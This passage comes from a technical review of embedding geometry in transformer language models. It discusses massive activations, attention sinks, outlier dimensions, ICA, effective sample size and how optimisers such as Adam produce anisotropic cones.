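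| Training data | Full model | Without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Many frequent tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The last row supports the idea that frequency contributes to outliers, though that model was also worse overall, which could have weakened its outliers. The middle row is evidence against this for the separator token, since making the token rarer left a single outlier whose removal did more damage. The experiment measures how much removing an outlier harms the model, not how large the coordinate is, and a model with one outlier may rely on it more than a model with two.

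### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produced about 40,000 hidden-state values, of which at most four were massive. The largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. All four lay in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occurred only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B they also occurred at words such as "and" and "of", and reached 7,100.

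In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's vector has an average squared length of about 8.8 million. If the coordinates of other tokens' vectors have a typical size of 0.4, each of those vectors has a squared length of about 650. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the first token would then account for about three quarters of the total squared length.

Sun and colleagues found no overlap between massive activations and outlier dimensions in the two LLaMA2 models. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it exceeded 6 at more than 6 per cent of tokens and in more than a quarter of the layers, in at least nine texts out of ten. That gave 10 coordinates in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model.

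Outlier dimensions and massive activations are harder to separate in GPT-2. Sun and colleagues place its massive activations at the first token, and Timkey and van Schijndel included first tokens in their sample. In layer 9, distances computed without the three highest-variance coordinates had an r² of only 0.002 with the original distances. First tokens made up less than 1 per cent of that sample, but a few enormous vectors can dominate the variation in distances. First tokens can't explain the cone, because the other tokens still had an average cosine of about 0.6 with one another.

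Massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they emerge in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the jump to a single feed-forward block whose behaviour depends on one coordinate of its input. When that coordinate is large enough, or small enough in some models, the block's output approaches a quadratic function that combines a few columns of its last weight matrix. Those columns have extreme entries in the coordinates where massive activations appear, and the quadratic growth makes the output very large.

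Massive activations can be large enough to overflow. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how values in Gemma 3 exceeded about 65,500, the largest number the 16-bit format float16 can represent, and became infinite.

### From a massive activation to an attention sink

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention although it carries little relevant content. Xiao and colleagues had described this pattern at the first token in 2023. Sun and colleagues connect it to massive activations, and their average values for LLaMA2-7B show how the process works:

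1. The first token enters a layer with values of about 2,557 and −1,507 in two coordinates and values below 1 in most others.
2. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, about 46. Before the learned gains, the two coordinates become 55 and −32, and a typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Whatever the first word was, the result is almost the same vector.
3. The layer computes the token's key and value from this vector by matrix multiplication, so they are also nearly the same in every text.
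4. Other tokens' queries give this key a slightly positive score and most other keys a negative one. The softmax function turns scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. If the sink scores 1 and each of 100 other tokens scores −5, the sink gets 80 per cent of the weight.
5. Every token therefore receives a large share of the same value vector, which acts like a constant added to the attention output.

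This arrangement likely arises because an attention head's weights must sum to one. Even when no earlier token is relevant, the head must distribute its full weight, and it can harmlessly put most of that weight on a sink.

Interventions support the view that massive activations work as constants. When Sun and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's four massive activations to zero in layer 2, accuracy on a set of reasoning tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent and perplexity became infinite. Setting them to their average values left accuracy and perplexity almost unchanged. Performance therefore depends on these activations being large, but their small variations between texts carry almost no useful information.

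Sun and colleagues then trained a GPT-2 model with one extra learned key and value in each attention head, which supplied the constant directly. This model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations. Adding an ordinary sink token to the input did not remove them. They ran the test only on a small GPT-2 model.

### Models without massive activations

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, removed the sum-to-one rule. For scores x₁, …, x_N, the weight on token i is

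max(exp(xᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |exp(xⱼ) − 1|.

A token with a negative score gets a weight of exactly zero, but its score still adds to the denominator. Scores of 1, −1 and −1 give weights of 0.58, 0 and 0. If every score is negative, the head contributes nothing, so it doesn't need a sink.

They trained models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. In the smaller model, softpick cut the kurtosis of the hidden states from 33,510 to 340 and reduced the largest magnitude from 240 to 45. Benchmark scores were about the same as with softmax. With softpick, no head gave the first token more than 30 per cent of its attention on average, whereas 63 per cent of heads did with softmax.

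This kurtosis is computed over all coordinates, tokens and layers together. Differences in scale between layers would raise it even if each layer were Gaussian, so it can't be compared with the kurtosis of a single coordinate. The drop is still strong evidence against massive activations in the new model, but 340 is very far from the Gaussian value of 3.

At 1.8 billion parameters, softpick again reduced kurtosis, from 74,457 to 2,193, but the model performed worse than the softmax model. It correctly predicted the last word of a passage 43.5 per cent of the time, compared with 49.4 per cent for softmax. About a fifth of its attention heads produced almost no output at nearly all tokens, which may have wasted capacity.

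Zuhri and colleagues also compared several variants in short training runs at the smaller size. Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the softmax weights but multiplies the attention output by a learned gate, so a head can reduce its output. The rectified variant gives zero weight to negative scores but makes the other weights sum to one. The sink column gives the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3.

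| Attention variant | Kurtosis | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 6,453 | 35% |
| Rectified | 11,055 | 26% |
| Learned term added to the denominator, as in GPT-OSS | 1,800 | 9% |
| 1 added to the denominator | 574 | 16% |
| Softpick | 282 | 0% |
| Gated attention | 136 | 2% |

All four methods that let a head reduce its total output lowered the kurtosis, while the rectified variant did not. This supports the sum-to-one explanation, though the runs were too short to compare the models' abilities. The result does not fit easily with the GPT-2 experiments of Kaul and colleagues, in which adding 1 to the denominator did not remove the outliers unless the optimiser was also changed. Changing the attention formula may affect massive activations at the first token, while changing the optimiser may affect coordinates that are extreme at many tokens.

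Outlier-safe pretraining, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces Adam with an optimiser that doesn't favour particular axes, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026). Park and colleagues used it to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and the usual outliers did not appear. The larger softpick model was trained on about a tenth as much data, so this result is better evidence that outliers can be avoided in large training runs.

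Attention sinks can also exist without massive activations. McClendon and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues that weakened the gradients flowing through the value vectors during training. The massive activations shrank, but the attention sinks remained. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, and removing them may not change where the attention goes.

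### How they grow during training

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median across the public checkpoints of the Pythia models. Massive activations were absent at the start of training. By the end, the ratio had reached 83 in the 14-million-parameter model and 3,200 in the 12-billion-parameter model. It usually kept rising in middle layers, but peaked early and then fell in the first and last few layers.

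A curve with five free parameters fits these histories closely, with an average R² of 0.984 over 188 layers, but the fit does not identify the cause of the growth. A rising ratio also does not always mean that the massive activation is growing. In one layer of a 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues found that the ratio kept rising after the massive activation had begun to shrink, because the median was falling faster.

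Their study, from October 2026, also tested which coordinates become dominant. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed in their random seed had no coordinate in common among their top three. Within a run, the dominant coordinates were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Between step 16,000 and the end, the top three coordinates' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 per cent.

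Several coordinates can support the same attention sink, so suppressing only the largest may have little effect on it. At step 16,000, removing any one of the top three coordinates lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the large size of the sink token's vector helps control gradients. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients accumulate there. Normalisation divides the gradient by the vector's root-mean-square size, so a longer vector receives a smaller gradient. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient multiplied by this size stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. The effect depends on the length of the whole vector rather than on any particular coordinate.

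Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, limits the growth of massive activations. When McClendon and colleagues continued training from near the peak without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay, the median fell by 11 per cent, even at a constant learning rate. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so four times as much decay would roughly halve the peak.

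Adam counteracts the decay. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients supporting the large coordinates were about a hundredth as strong as the decay, too weak to maintain them alone. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which amplifies small but persistent gradients enough to resist the decay. This agrees with the evidence that Adam's treatment of individual coordinates produces outliers. The amplification doesn't explain why some large coordinates survive and others fade, since both groups received similar support.

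The controlled experiments on growth used the 51-million-parameter model, in which coordinate sizes formed a continuous range with no separate outliers. In fully trained Pythia models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, so the same interventions could have different effects.

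## Dependence between coordinates and between tokens

Two coordinates are independent if the value of one gives no information about the other. Zero correlation is a weaker property because it only rules out a linear trend between them. The two properties are equivalent when the coordinates are jointly Gaussian. Wang, Dong and Shang therefore assume the Gaussian shape that was in question when they infer independence in BERT from small covariances.

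### A scale that all coordinates share

Let g₁ and g₂ be independent standard Gaussian values, and let a coin flip choose a scale s with s² equal to 0.5 or 1.5. If x = s·g₁ and y = s·g₂, then both have variance 1, because s² averages 1, and their covariance is 0, because g₁ and g₂ are independent and average 0.

The dependence appears in the squares of the coordinates. The average of x²y² is the average of s⁴, which is (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25, whereas independence would give 1. Dividing the difference, 0.25, by the variance of x², 2.75, gives a correlation of 0.09 between x² and y². Each coordinate has a kurtosis of 3 × 1.25 = 3.75. In this cloud, y lies more than 3 units from zero about 0.7 per cent of the time overall, but 1.4 per cent of the time when x does too.

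A correlation of only 0.09 per pair has a large combined effect because 768 coordinates form 294,528 pairs. If these coordinates, each with a kurtosis of 3.75, were independent, the squared length of the vector would average 768 with a standard deviation of 46. With a shared scale, the standard deviation is 386, and the vectors separate into two groups with lengths near 19.6 and 33.9.

Whitening doesn't remove this dependence, because the covariance is already the identity. Rotation doesn't help either, because the distribution is the same in every direction. Dividing each vector by its length removes the scale but makes the squared coordinates slightly negatively correlated. Their sum is now fixed, so one large coordinate leaves less for the others, and with 768 coordinates the correlation between any two squares is −1/767. Layer normalisation has roughly this effect on BERT's vectors before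 gain and bias are applied.

Word frequency can produce a shared scale in real embeddings, because frequent tokens tend to vary more around their own mean than rare ones. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured variances for "once" and "winked" in BERT-base that are 1.52 and 0.48 times the average of the two. If the difference affected all coordinates equally, an even mixture of the two words, each centred on its own mean, would closely match the artificial example. Because of BERT's normalisation, such differences do not show in the embeddings' overall lengths, whereas the lengths of unnormalised hidden states vary widely.

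### Clusters

Clusters also make coordinates dependent. Four standard Gaussian clouds of equal size, centred at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), together have zero mean, a variance of 5.5 in every direction and no correlation between x and y. Yet if x is 4, the point almost certainly belongs to the cluster on the right, so y is probably near zero. After x and y are rescaled to variance 1, the average of x²y² is 0.33, below the value of 1 for independent coordinates, whereas a shared scale raises it above 1.

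Inside each cluster, the coordinates are independent, Gaussian and equally variable. An embedding cloud could likewise be far from Gaussian as a whole but close to Gaussian in each of its parts. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues for something similar in models such as BERT, identifying isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (curved surfaces with few dimensions) and concluding that isotropy does exist in the space. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) describes this finding as local isotropy, meaning that the embeddings look far more isotropic inside these structures than across the whole cloud.

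The evidence about isotropy depends on how it is measured. According to Rajaee and Pilehvar, Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity. Centring each cluster on its own mean brings the average cosine inside it close to zero, almost regardless of the cluster's shape. Rajaee and Pilehvar plotted a GPT-2 example in which random pairs had cosines near zero after the clusters were centred, but the vectors were still stretched along a line.

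Their I(W) scores, which are also affected by unequal variance, stayed close to zero inside GPT-2's clusters. RoBERTa's score was 0.015 after they subtracted one common mean, and it rose to 0.29 with three clusters and 0.60 with 20, a larger increase than BERT's.

Even this increase does not establish that the clusters are real. Rajaee and Pilehvar used k-means, which places k centres so that the vectors lie as close as possible to their nearest centre, and it will divide any cloud into k parts whether or not the cloud contains clusters. The earlier stretched Gaussian cloud has no clusters, but k-means with 20 centres would cut its long direction into 20 slices. Within a slice, the variance along that direction would fall from 384 to less than 3, and its share of the total variance would fall from 50 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

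The content of the clusters is better evidence that they exist. Many of Rajaee and Pilehvar's clusters consisted largely of punctuation or function words. Verbs separated by tense, sometimes more than by meaning. In BERT, two uses of a verb with the same meaning but different tenses were 14.9 apart on average, compared with 14.2 for uses with the same tense but different meanings.

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that isotropy is incompatible with clusters. This is too strong if isotropy means only zero mean and equal variance, because the four-cluster cloud meets both conditions. But isotropy and clusters are hard to combine in high dimensions. The centres of 20 clusters can differ in at most 19 directions, so in a 768-dimensional space, well-separated clusters will usually concentrate the variance in those few directions.

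### Near-Gaussian within a class

Sorting embeddings by a label not derived from them, such as the topic of a news article, avoids the problem with k-means. Two studies examined single coordinates within such classes.

Turazza, Picone and Mamei (2026), in *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family*, used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and took the vector of the marker at the start of each text. For each class and coordinate they computed the skewness and excess kurtosis, then averaged the absolute values so that positive and negative skewness would not cancel. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, measured coordinates of Llama-3.2-3B in the same way but averaged the signed values. The two studies share three datasets: AG News (four news topics), DBpedia-14 (14 kinds of encyclopaedia entry) and SST-2 (positive and negative film reviews).

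| Dataset | DistilBERT, absolute skewness | DistilBERT, absolute excess kurtosis | Llama-3.2-3B, kurtosis | Llama-3.2-3B, coordinates judged normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.17 | 0.24 | 3.41 | 99.95% |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 3.99 | 91.3% |
| SST-2 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 3.59 | 99.9% |
| Gaussian value | 0 | 0 | 3 | |

The DistilBERT values are small, with an absolute excess kurtosis on AG News of only 0.55 even at the 90th percentile. Image embeddings from ResNet-18 were much further from Gaussian, with an average absolute excess kurtosis between 4 and 11. Turazza and colleagues describe the values as approximations from class counts, sums and second moments, but these quantities don't determine skewness or kurtosis, so the calculation must have used other information.

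The last column is weaker evidence. Haider and colleagues counted a coordinate as practically normal if its cumulative distribution never differed from the Gaussian one by more than 0.1. The largest difference is about 0.06 for both a Laplace distribution, which has a kurtosis of 6, and a uniform distribution, so both would count as practically normal.

Pooling classes with different means can make Gaussian coordinates non-Gaussian, as Haider and colleagues found for the coordinates that responded most strongly to the labels. The effect depends on how common each class is, and rare classes can produce heavy tails even if no class has heavy tails on its own. Two equally common Gaussian classes whose means are two standard deviations apart give a pooled kurtosis of 2.5. If one class makes up 5 per cent of the data and the means are five standard deviations apart, the pooled skewness is 1.65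 and the kurtosis is 7.4.

Wang, Dong and Shang found an average kurtosis of 3.96 in pooled BERT coordinates, with some coordinates far higher, which is consistent with this account. But they measured token vectors from a different model, and Turazza and colleagues report only within-class values. A direct test would compute the kurtosis of the same vectors before and after sorting them into classes.

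Even if every coordinate is Gaussian within a class, the whole vector may not be jointly Gaussian. If every class were jointly Gaussian, then with enough data the best classifier would be a quadratic one with a separate covariance matrix for each class. In one comparison on AG News, with vectors reduced to 256 dimensions, Turazza and colleagues found that the quadratic classifier was 68.2 per cent accurate, while a linear classifier that assumes the same covariance for every class was 88.9 per cent accurate. Estimation error may explain some of the gap, since each covariance matrix has 32,896 distinct entries, but the result is a reason for caution about assuming joint Gaussianity.

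### Finding axes with independent component analysis

Independent component analysis, or ICA, uses non-Gaussian structure to choose axes. It assumes that each embedding is a linear mixture of independent quantities and tries to undo the mixing. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied it in these steps:

1. Subtract the mean from every embedding.
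2. Whiten the result by dividing each principal component by its standard deviation. The covariance is now the identity and stays so under any rotation, so it can't help to choose between sets of axes.
3. Find the rotation that makes the distribution along each axis as far from Gaussian as possible. Their program, FastICA, averages log cosh(x) along each axis and compares the result with its Gaussian value, about 0.375.
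4. Flip each axis so that its skewness is positive, and sort the axes by skewness. This step is a convention, because ICA leaves the sign and order of the axes open.

The third step works because a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so the original quantities should be less Gaussian than any mixture of them. In the coin-flip square, each coordinate has a kurtosis of 1 along the original axes. At an angle θ to those axes, the kurtosis is 3 − 2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which rises to 2 at 45 degrees. Choosing the directions where kurtosis is furthest from 3, the Gaussian value, therefore recovers the original axes.

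ICA can identify particular axes only if the whitened cloud's distribution differs between directions. A whitened Gaussian cloud has the same distribution along every axis, with a kurtosis of 3, so ICA has no basis for preferring one rotation. The shared-scale cloud is non-Gaussian, but its kurtosis is 3.75 in every direction, so ICA can't single out an axis there either.

Yamagiwa and colleagues first analysed 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors and found axes on which the words with the most extreme values shared a theme, such as dishes, cars, films, or Italian or Japanese names and places. Most words had large values on only a few axes. For example, "Ferrari" was high on the car and Italian axes, and "Kurosawa" on the film and Japanese ones.

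To measure how coherent the themes were, they added an unrelated intruder word to the top five words of each axis. The intruder was 1.57 times as far from the five words as they were from one another. The ratio was 1.13 for principal components and 1.26 for varimax, an older rotation method.

They then ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for 50,000 words in each of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, without using translations. They used a dictionary only to match each English axis with the most strongly correlated axis in each other language. Many matched axes shared a theme, such as first names, ships and the sea, or plants. Choosing the best match from 300 axes favours high correlations, but principal components matched in the same way correlated much less strongly.

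The axes also matched between fastText and BERT-base's contextual embeddings of 100,000 tokens from news text. Several image models shared axes with one another and with fastText, using the names of the pictured objects to link images to words.

Searching for the least Gaussian directions can produce spurious structure when there are few vectors per dimension. Here there were more than 100 vectors per dimension, and similar axes appeared in separately trained models, so the structure is unlikely to be due to chance.

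Although languages share many themes, a word's position along the 300 matched axes usually doesn't identify its translation. When Yamagiwa and colleagues used these axes to translate English words into five other languages, the top answer was correct 19.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for principal components and 84.7 per cent for a linear map fitted to known translations. Their description of ICA as comparable to the supervised methods holds only for a method restricted to rotations, and only after they had randomly rotated and stretched each language's vectors. In that test both scored about 19 per cent, while the unrestricted linear map scored 55.3 per cent.

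### The dependence that ICA leaves

ICA makes the components as independent as a rotation allows, but some dependence can remain. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the remaining dependence in 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. For two whitened components Sᵢ and Sⱼ, they computed the average of Sᵢ²Sⱼ², which is 1 under independence and 1.25 in the shared-scale cloud.

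| Themes of the two components | Average of Sᵢ²Sⱼ² |
|---|---|
| DNA and acids | 2.32 |
| Greece and gods | 2.00 |
| Dishes and beer | 1.93 |
| Greece and archaeology | 1.61 |
| Dishes and scholars or statesmen | 0.99 |
| Processors and population statistics | 0.98 |

Components with related themes depend on each other because some words belong to both themes. "Ribose", a sugar in genetic material, has large values on both the DNA and acid axes, and "Demeter" on both the Greek and goddess axes. The dependence comes from many words, since the six that contribute most to the DNA and acid value account for only about 5 per cent of its excess over 1.

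Oyama and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini which of two components was more closely related to a third. It chose the one with the strongest dependence on the third 69 per cent of the time and one with weak dependence 27 per cent of the time. The remaining comparisons were undecided.

A strong scale shared by the whole vector would raise the value for every pair. The pairs with values near 1 therefore suggest that most of the remaining dependence in these vectors comes from overlapping themes rather than a shared scale, although clusters could hide a shared scale by lowering some values. The measurements cover only static embeddings. In contextual embeddings, differences in spread between frequent and rare tokens could make a shared scale more important.

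### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Like ICA, it relies on the data being non-Gaussian. A feature that is absent from 99 per cent of tokens and has a fixed strength in the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. In an isotropic Gaussian cloud, any rotated copy of a dictionary would do equally well, so the directions learned in training would be arbitrary. A sparse autoencoder can learn many more directions than there are dimensions, while ICA finds at most one component per dimension. *ICA Lens* (2026) compares the two methods in three families of language models and finds related but different directions. ICA directions often respond to a range of tokens related to a concept, while autoencoder features more often respond to particular tokens. In tests of how well a few directions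 can detect a concept, ICA was competitive with sparse autoencoders and consistently better than principal components.

### Tokens from the same text

Tokens in one text are also dependent on one another. A text about dogs repeats "dog" more often than chance would predict, and Ethayarajh found that the embeddings of one word's occurrences remain more alike than those of different words. The tokens also share a subject and a style, and attention computes each hidden state partly from the others. The forum post *transformers resist their own architecture* reports that tokens in GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT belonged to a cluster about half the time, across layers and prompts. This is only indirect evidence of dependence, because clusters would not make a text's tokens dependent if each cluster were equally common in every text.

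Dependence between tokens reduces the amount of information in a sample. Suppose that each text has m tokens and that the values of a coordinate at any two of them have correlation ρ, while different texts are independent. The average over N tokens is then only as precise as an average over

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. The formula follows from adding up the covariances of all pairs within a text. Wang, Dong and Shang's sample of 224,970 BERT vectors from 4,000 sentences, about 56 per sentence, is a useful example:

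| Correlation between tokens of a sentence | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 224,970 |
| 0.01 | about 145,000 |
| 0.05 | about 60,000 |
| 0.2 | about 19,000 |
| 1 | 4,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, too weak to notice in a plot, reduces the effective sample size by almost three quarters. The loss grows with text length. With 10,000 tokens from 20 texts of 500 tokens each and a correlation of 0.2, the mean is only as precise as one from about 100 independent tokens.

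The effective sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated. Covariances involve products of two values, and for Gaussian data with independent coordinates, the correlation between such products at two tokens is ρ² instead of ρ. The same 10,000 tokens therefore count as about 480 for estimating covariances between coordinates. A cloud with equal variance in all 768 directions has a true participation ratio of 768, but the measured value would be about 290, compared with 713 for 10,000 independent tokens, so the cloud would look strongly anisotropic because its tokens came from too few texts.

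Real correlations vary with the distance between tokens and across coordinates, so no single ρ describes a model. Taking one token from each of many texts avoids the dependence between tokens in the same text. Researchers who need every token can estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole texts and recomputing the result, which preserves the dependence within each text. Resampling single tokens would treat them as independent and make the estimates look more precise than they are.

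## Why training produces these shapes

Explanations of the cone and of unequal variance concern two sets of vectors, the token table and the hidden states, which papers often discuss together. The token table holds one static embedding per vocabulary entry. Many models use it both to look up input vectors and to score candidates for the next token, which is called weight tying. A cause that gives the token table a shared mean may not give the hidden states one, and a shared mean in either set does not imply unequal variance.

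### Rare tokens and the softmax gradient

A language model scores each token i by taking the inner product of its last hidden state h with the token's row eᵢ in the table. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(⟨eᵢ, h⟩) / Σⱼ exp(⟨eⱼ, h⟩), and the training loss is −log pₜ, where t is the correct token. The gradient of the loss with respect to eᵢ is

(pᵢ − 1)h if i = t, and pᵢh otherwise.

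A gradient descent step with learning rate η moves the correct token's row by η(1 − pₜ)h, towards the hidden state h, and every other row by −ηpᵢh, away from it.

A common token receives both kinds of push. A token that is never the correct answer receives only the second kind, so its total movement is −η times the sum of pᵢh over all predictions. If the hidden states have a shared mean m, and pᵢ doesn't depend much on context, this sum points along m. All unused tokens then move in the direction −m, and very rare tokens do nearly the same. This holds only if the hidden states already form a cone, because with a mean of zero the pushes would largely cancel.

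In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) considered a word that never occurs in the training data, with the rest of the model held fixed. They proved that if some direction has a negative inner product with every hidden state, the word's row in the output embedding matrix grows without limit along such a direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region containing them all, does not contain the origin.

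Layer normalisation nearly guarantees that some direction has a negative inner product with every hidden state. Before gain and bias, the coordinates zᵢ of a normalised vector sum to zero. Afterwards hᵢ = gᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, so Σhᵢ/gᵢ equals Σbᵢ/gᵢ, which is the same for every token. Unless this sum is exactly zero, either (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d) or its negative is such a direction. This condition is much weaker than requiring the hidden states to lie in a narrow cone. If the sum is tiny, they lie on a hyperplane that passes very close to the origin, and their average cosine similarity can be close to 0. The proof doesn't cover RMSNorm, whose normalised coordinates need not sum to zero.

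BERT's 994 placeholder entries are a good test of this argument because they never occur as correct answers. If the argument is right, their rows should all point in nearly the same direction, and Hadfield's measurements imply that they do. The rows of rare tokens partly share that direction. Biś and colleagues (2021) found that the placeholders had an average cosine of 0.63 with a group of rare tokens, but only 0.27 with a group of very frequent ones.

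Gao and colleagues also tried to remove the cone by penalizing the average cosine between rows in the training loss. Test perplexity on a small Wikipedia corpus fell from 65.8 to 64.1, and the score of an English-to-German translation model rose from 27.3 to 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The cone was therefore not necessary for good performance. The experiment doesn't identify the cause of the cone, because the penalty shrinks the shared direction whatever produced it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the cone can still form under certain conditions despite the penalty.

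### Why the pushes cancel under SGD but not under Adam

The rare-token argument omits the constraint that each prediction's update leaves the mean of the table unchanged. The correct token's row moves towards h by an amount proportional to 1 − pₜ. The other rows move away from h by amounts proportional to their probabilities, which also add up to 1 − pₜ, so the movements sum to zero.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, use this to revise an explanation by Biś and colleagues, who called the shared push on all incorrect tokens the "common enemy effect". Biś and colleagues had traced the table's anisotropy to a shift of its mean, and found that subtracting the mean made the table nearly isotropic. But under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the shared push can't shift the mean and can only move rare and common tokens apart.

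Adam breaks the balance because it divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured these averages during training and found that they were roughly proportional to token frequency, with an average R² of 0.85. The embeddings of rare tokens therefore receive much larger updates relative to their gradients.

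For example, suppose one common token occurs 100 times as often as each of 100 rare tokens. Over some stretch of training, its row receives a total push of +1 along m, and each rare row receives −0.01, so the pushes sum to zero. If Adam's divisor is 1 for the rare tokens, it is √100 = 10 for the common token, so the common row moves by +0.1 and the rare rows together move by −1. These moves sum to −0.9, so the mean of the table drifts in the direction −m. This agrees with *Rare Words Degenerate All Words* (Yu et al., 2021), which traces the problem especially to the training of rare words.

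Elhage and colleagues investigated a different effect of Adam, in which scaling the coordinates unequally may produce outliers. The mean drifts because the tokens are scaled unequally, so rotating the axes would not remove the drift.

Coupled Adam directly tests this explanation. It replaces each token's running average with the average over the whole vocabulary, so all rows have the same divisor in a given coordinate and the updates again sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in this step. The table shows the length of the mean row divided by the average row length, and the test loss.

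| Model size | Training tokens | Mean ratio, Adam | Mean ratio, Coupled Adam | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.40 | 0.06 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
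| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

The average cosine, roughly the square of this ratio, fell from about 0.67 to 0.001 in the smallest model. The average correlation between the rows' cosines and human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57. The loss improved in the small models but was slightly worse in the large ones, unless they trained on four times as much data. Each large model comes from a single run, so the differences of 0.001 and 0.002 are too small to interpret.

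Using SGD for the token table alone also prevented the cone, keeping the mean ratio at 0.02 or below in the 125-million-parameter model. With 20 billion training tokens, the loss was 3.00, slightly better than with standard Adam, so poor training can't explain the cone's absence.

Some of the shift remains under Coupled Adam and grows with the amount of training data. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause, but they did not test this. In a tied table, each row also receives gradients from its use as an input, and these need not cancel.

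Coupled Adam removes the shared mean but not the unequal variance. In the smallest model, the mean accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of the rows' squared length, yet the token table's largest singular value is nearly 60 times its smallest. The experiments measure only this table, so they do not show how much of the cone in the hidden states comes from the same cause.

### Cones without words

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) looked for the cone in models where rare words should matter little. They measured the average cosine between hidden states in four families of models that read characters or bytes. All had a clear cone in at least one layer, and cosines tended to be higher in the models that also predicted characters or bytes than in those that predicted words or word fragments. In three speech models, wav2vec 2.0,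 HuBERT and Whisper, the average was at least 0.2 in every layer.

This is strong evidence that hidden states can form a cone without a large vocabulary of rare words, but it doesn't refute the rare-token mechanism in models that have such a vocabulary. Byte models also have some unused symbols, since 13 of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8 text.

The results for images are more mixed. Among transformers, MiT appeared isotropic and ViT had low cosine similarities in every layer. Most convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring parts of an image without attention, were also isotropic, though ResNet-50 was not. Batch normalisation could explain part of this isotropy, since it subtracts the mean of each feature, but ConvNeXt was isotropic without it.

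A high average cosine between random pairs of vectors always implies a shared direction, whatever the lengths of the vectors. Godey and colleagues conclude that the cone does not always come from a shift of the mean, because in some models the average cosine was not correlated across layers with the length of the mean vector. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the correlation can disappear when the overall length of the vectors changes from layer to layer.

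### Queries and keys that drift together

Godey and colleagues propose that self-attention itself favours a shared direction. They first fed an untrained BERT layer random token vectors plus a common vector of adjustable length. At every length, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. As the common vector grew, the attention weights also became sharper, with each token putting more of its weight on a few others.

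They then tracked queries and keys across the training checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models. In almost every attention head, the mean query and the mean key came to point in similar or opposite directions. The directions were mostly similar in the first layers and mostly opposite in the last. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because random directions in a head's 64 dimensions would have cosines around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.125. Attention became sharper over the same period.

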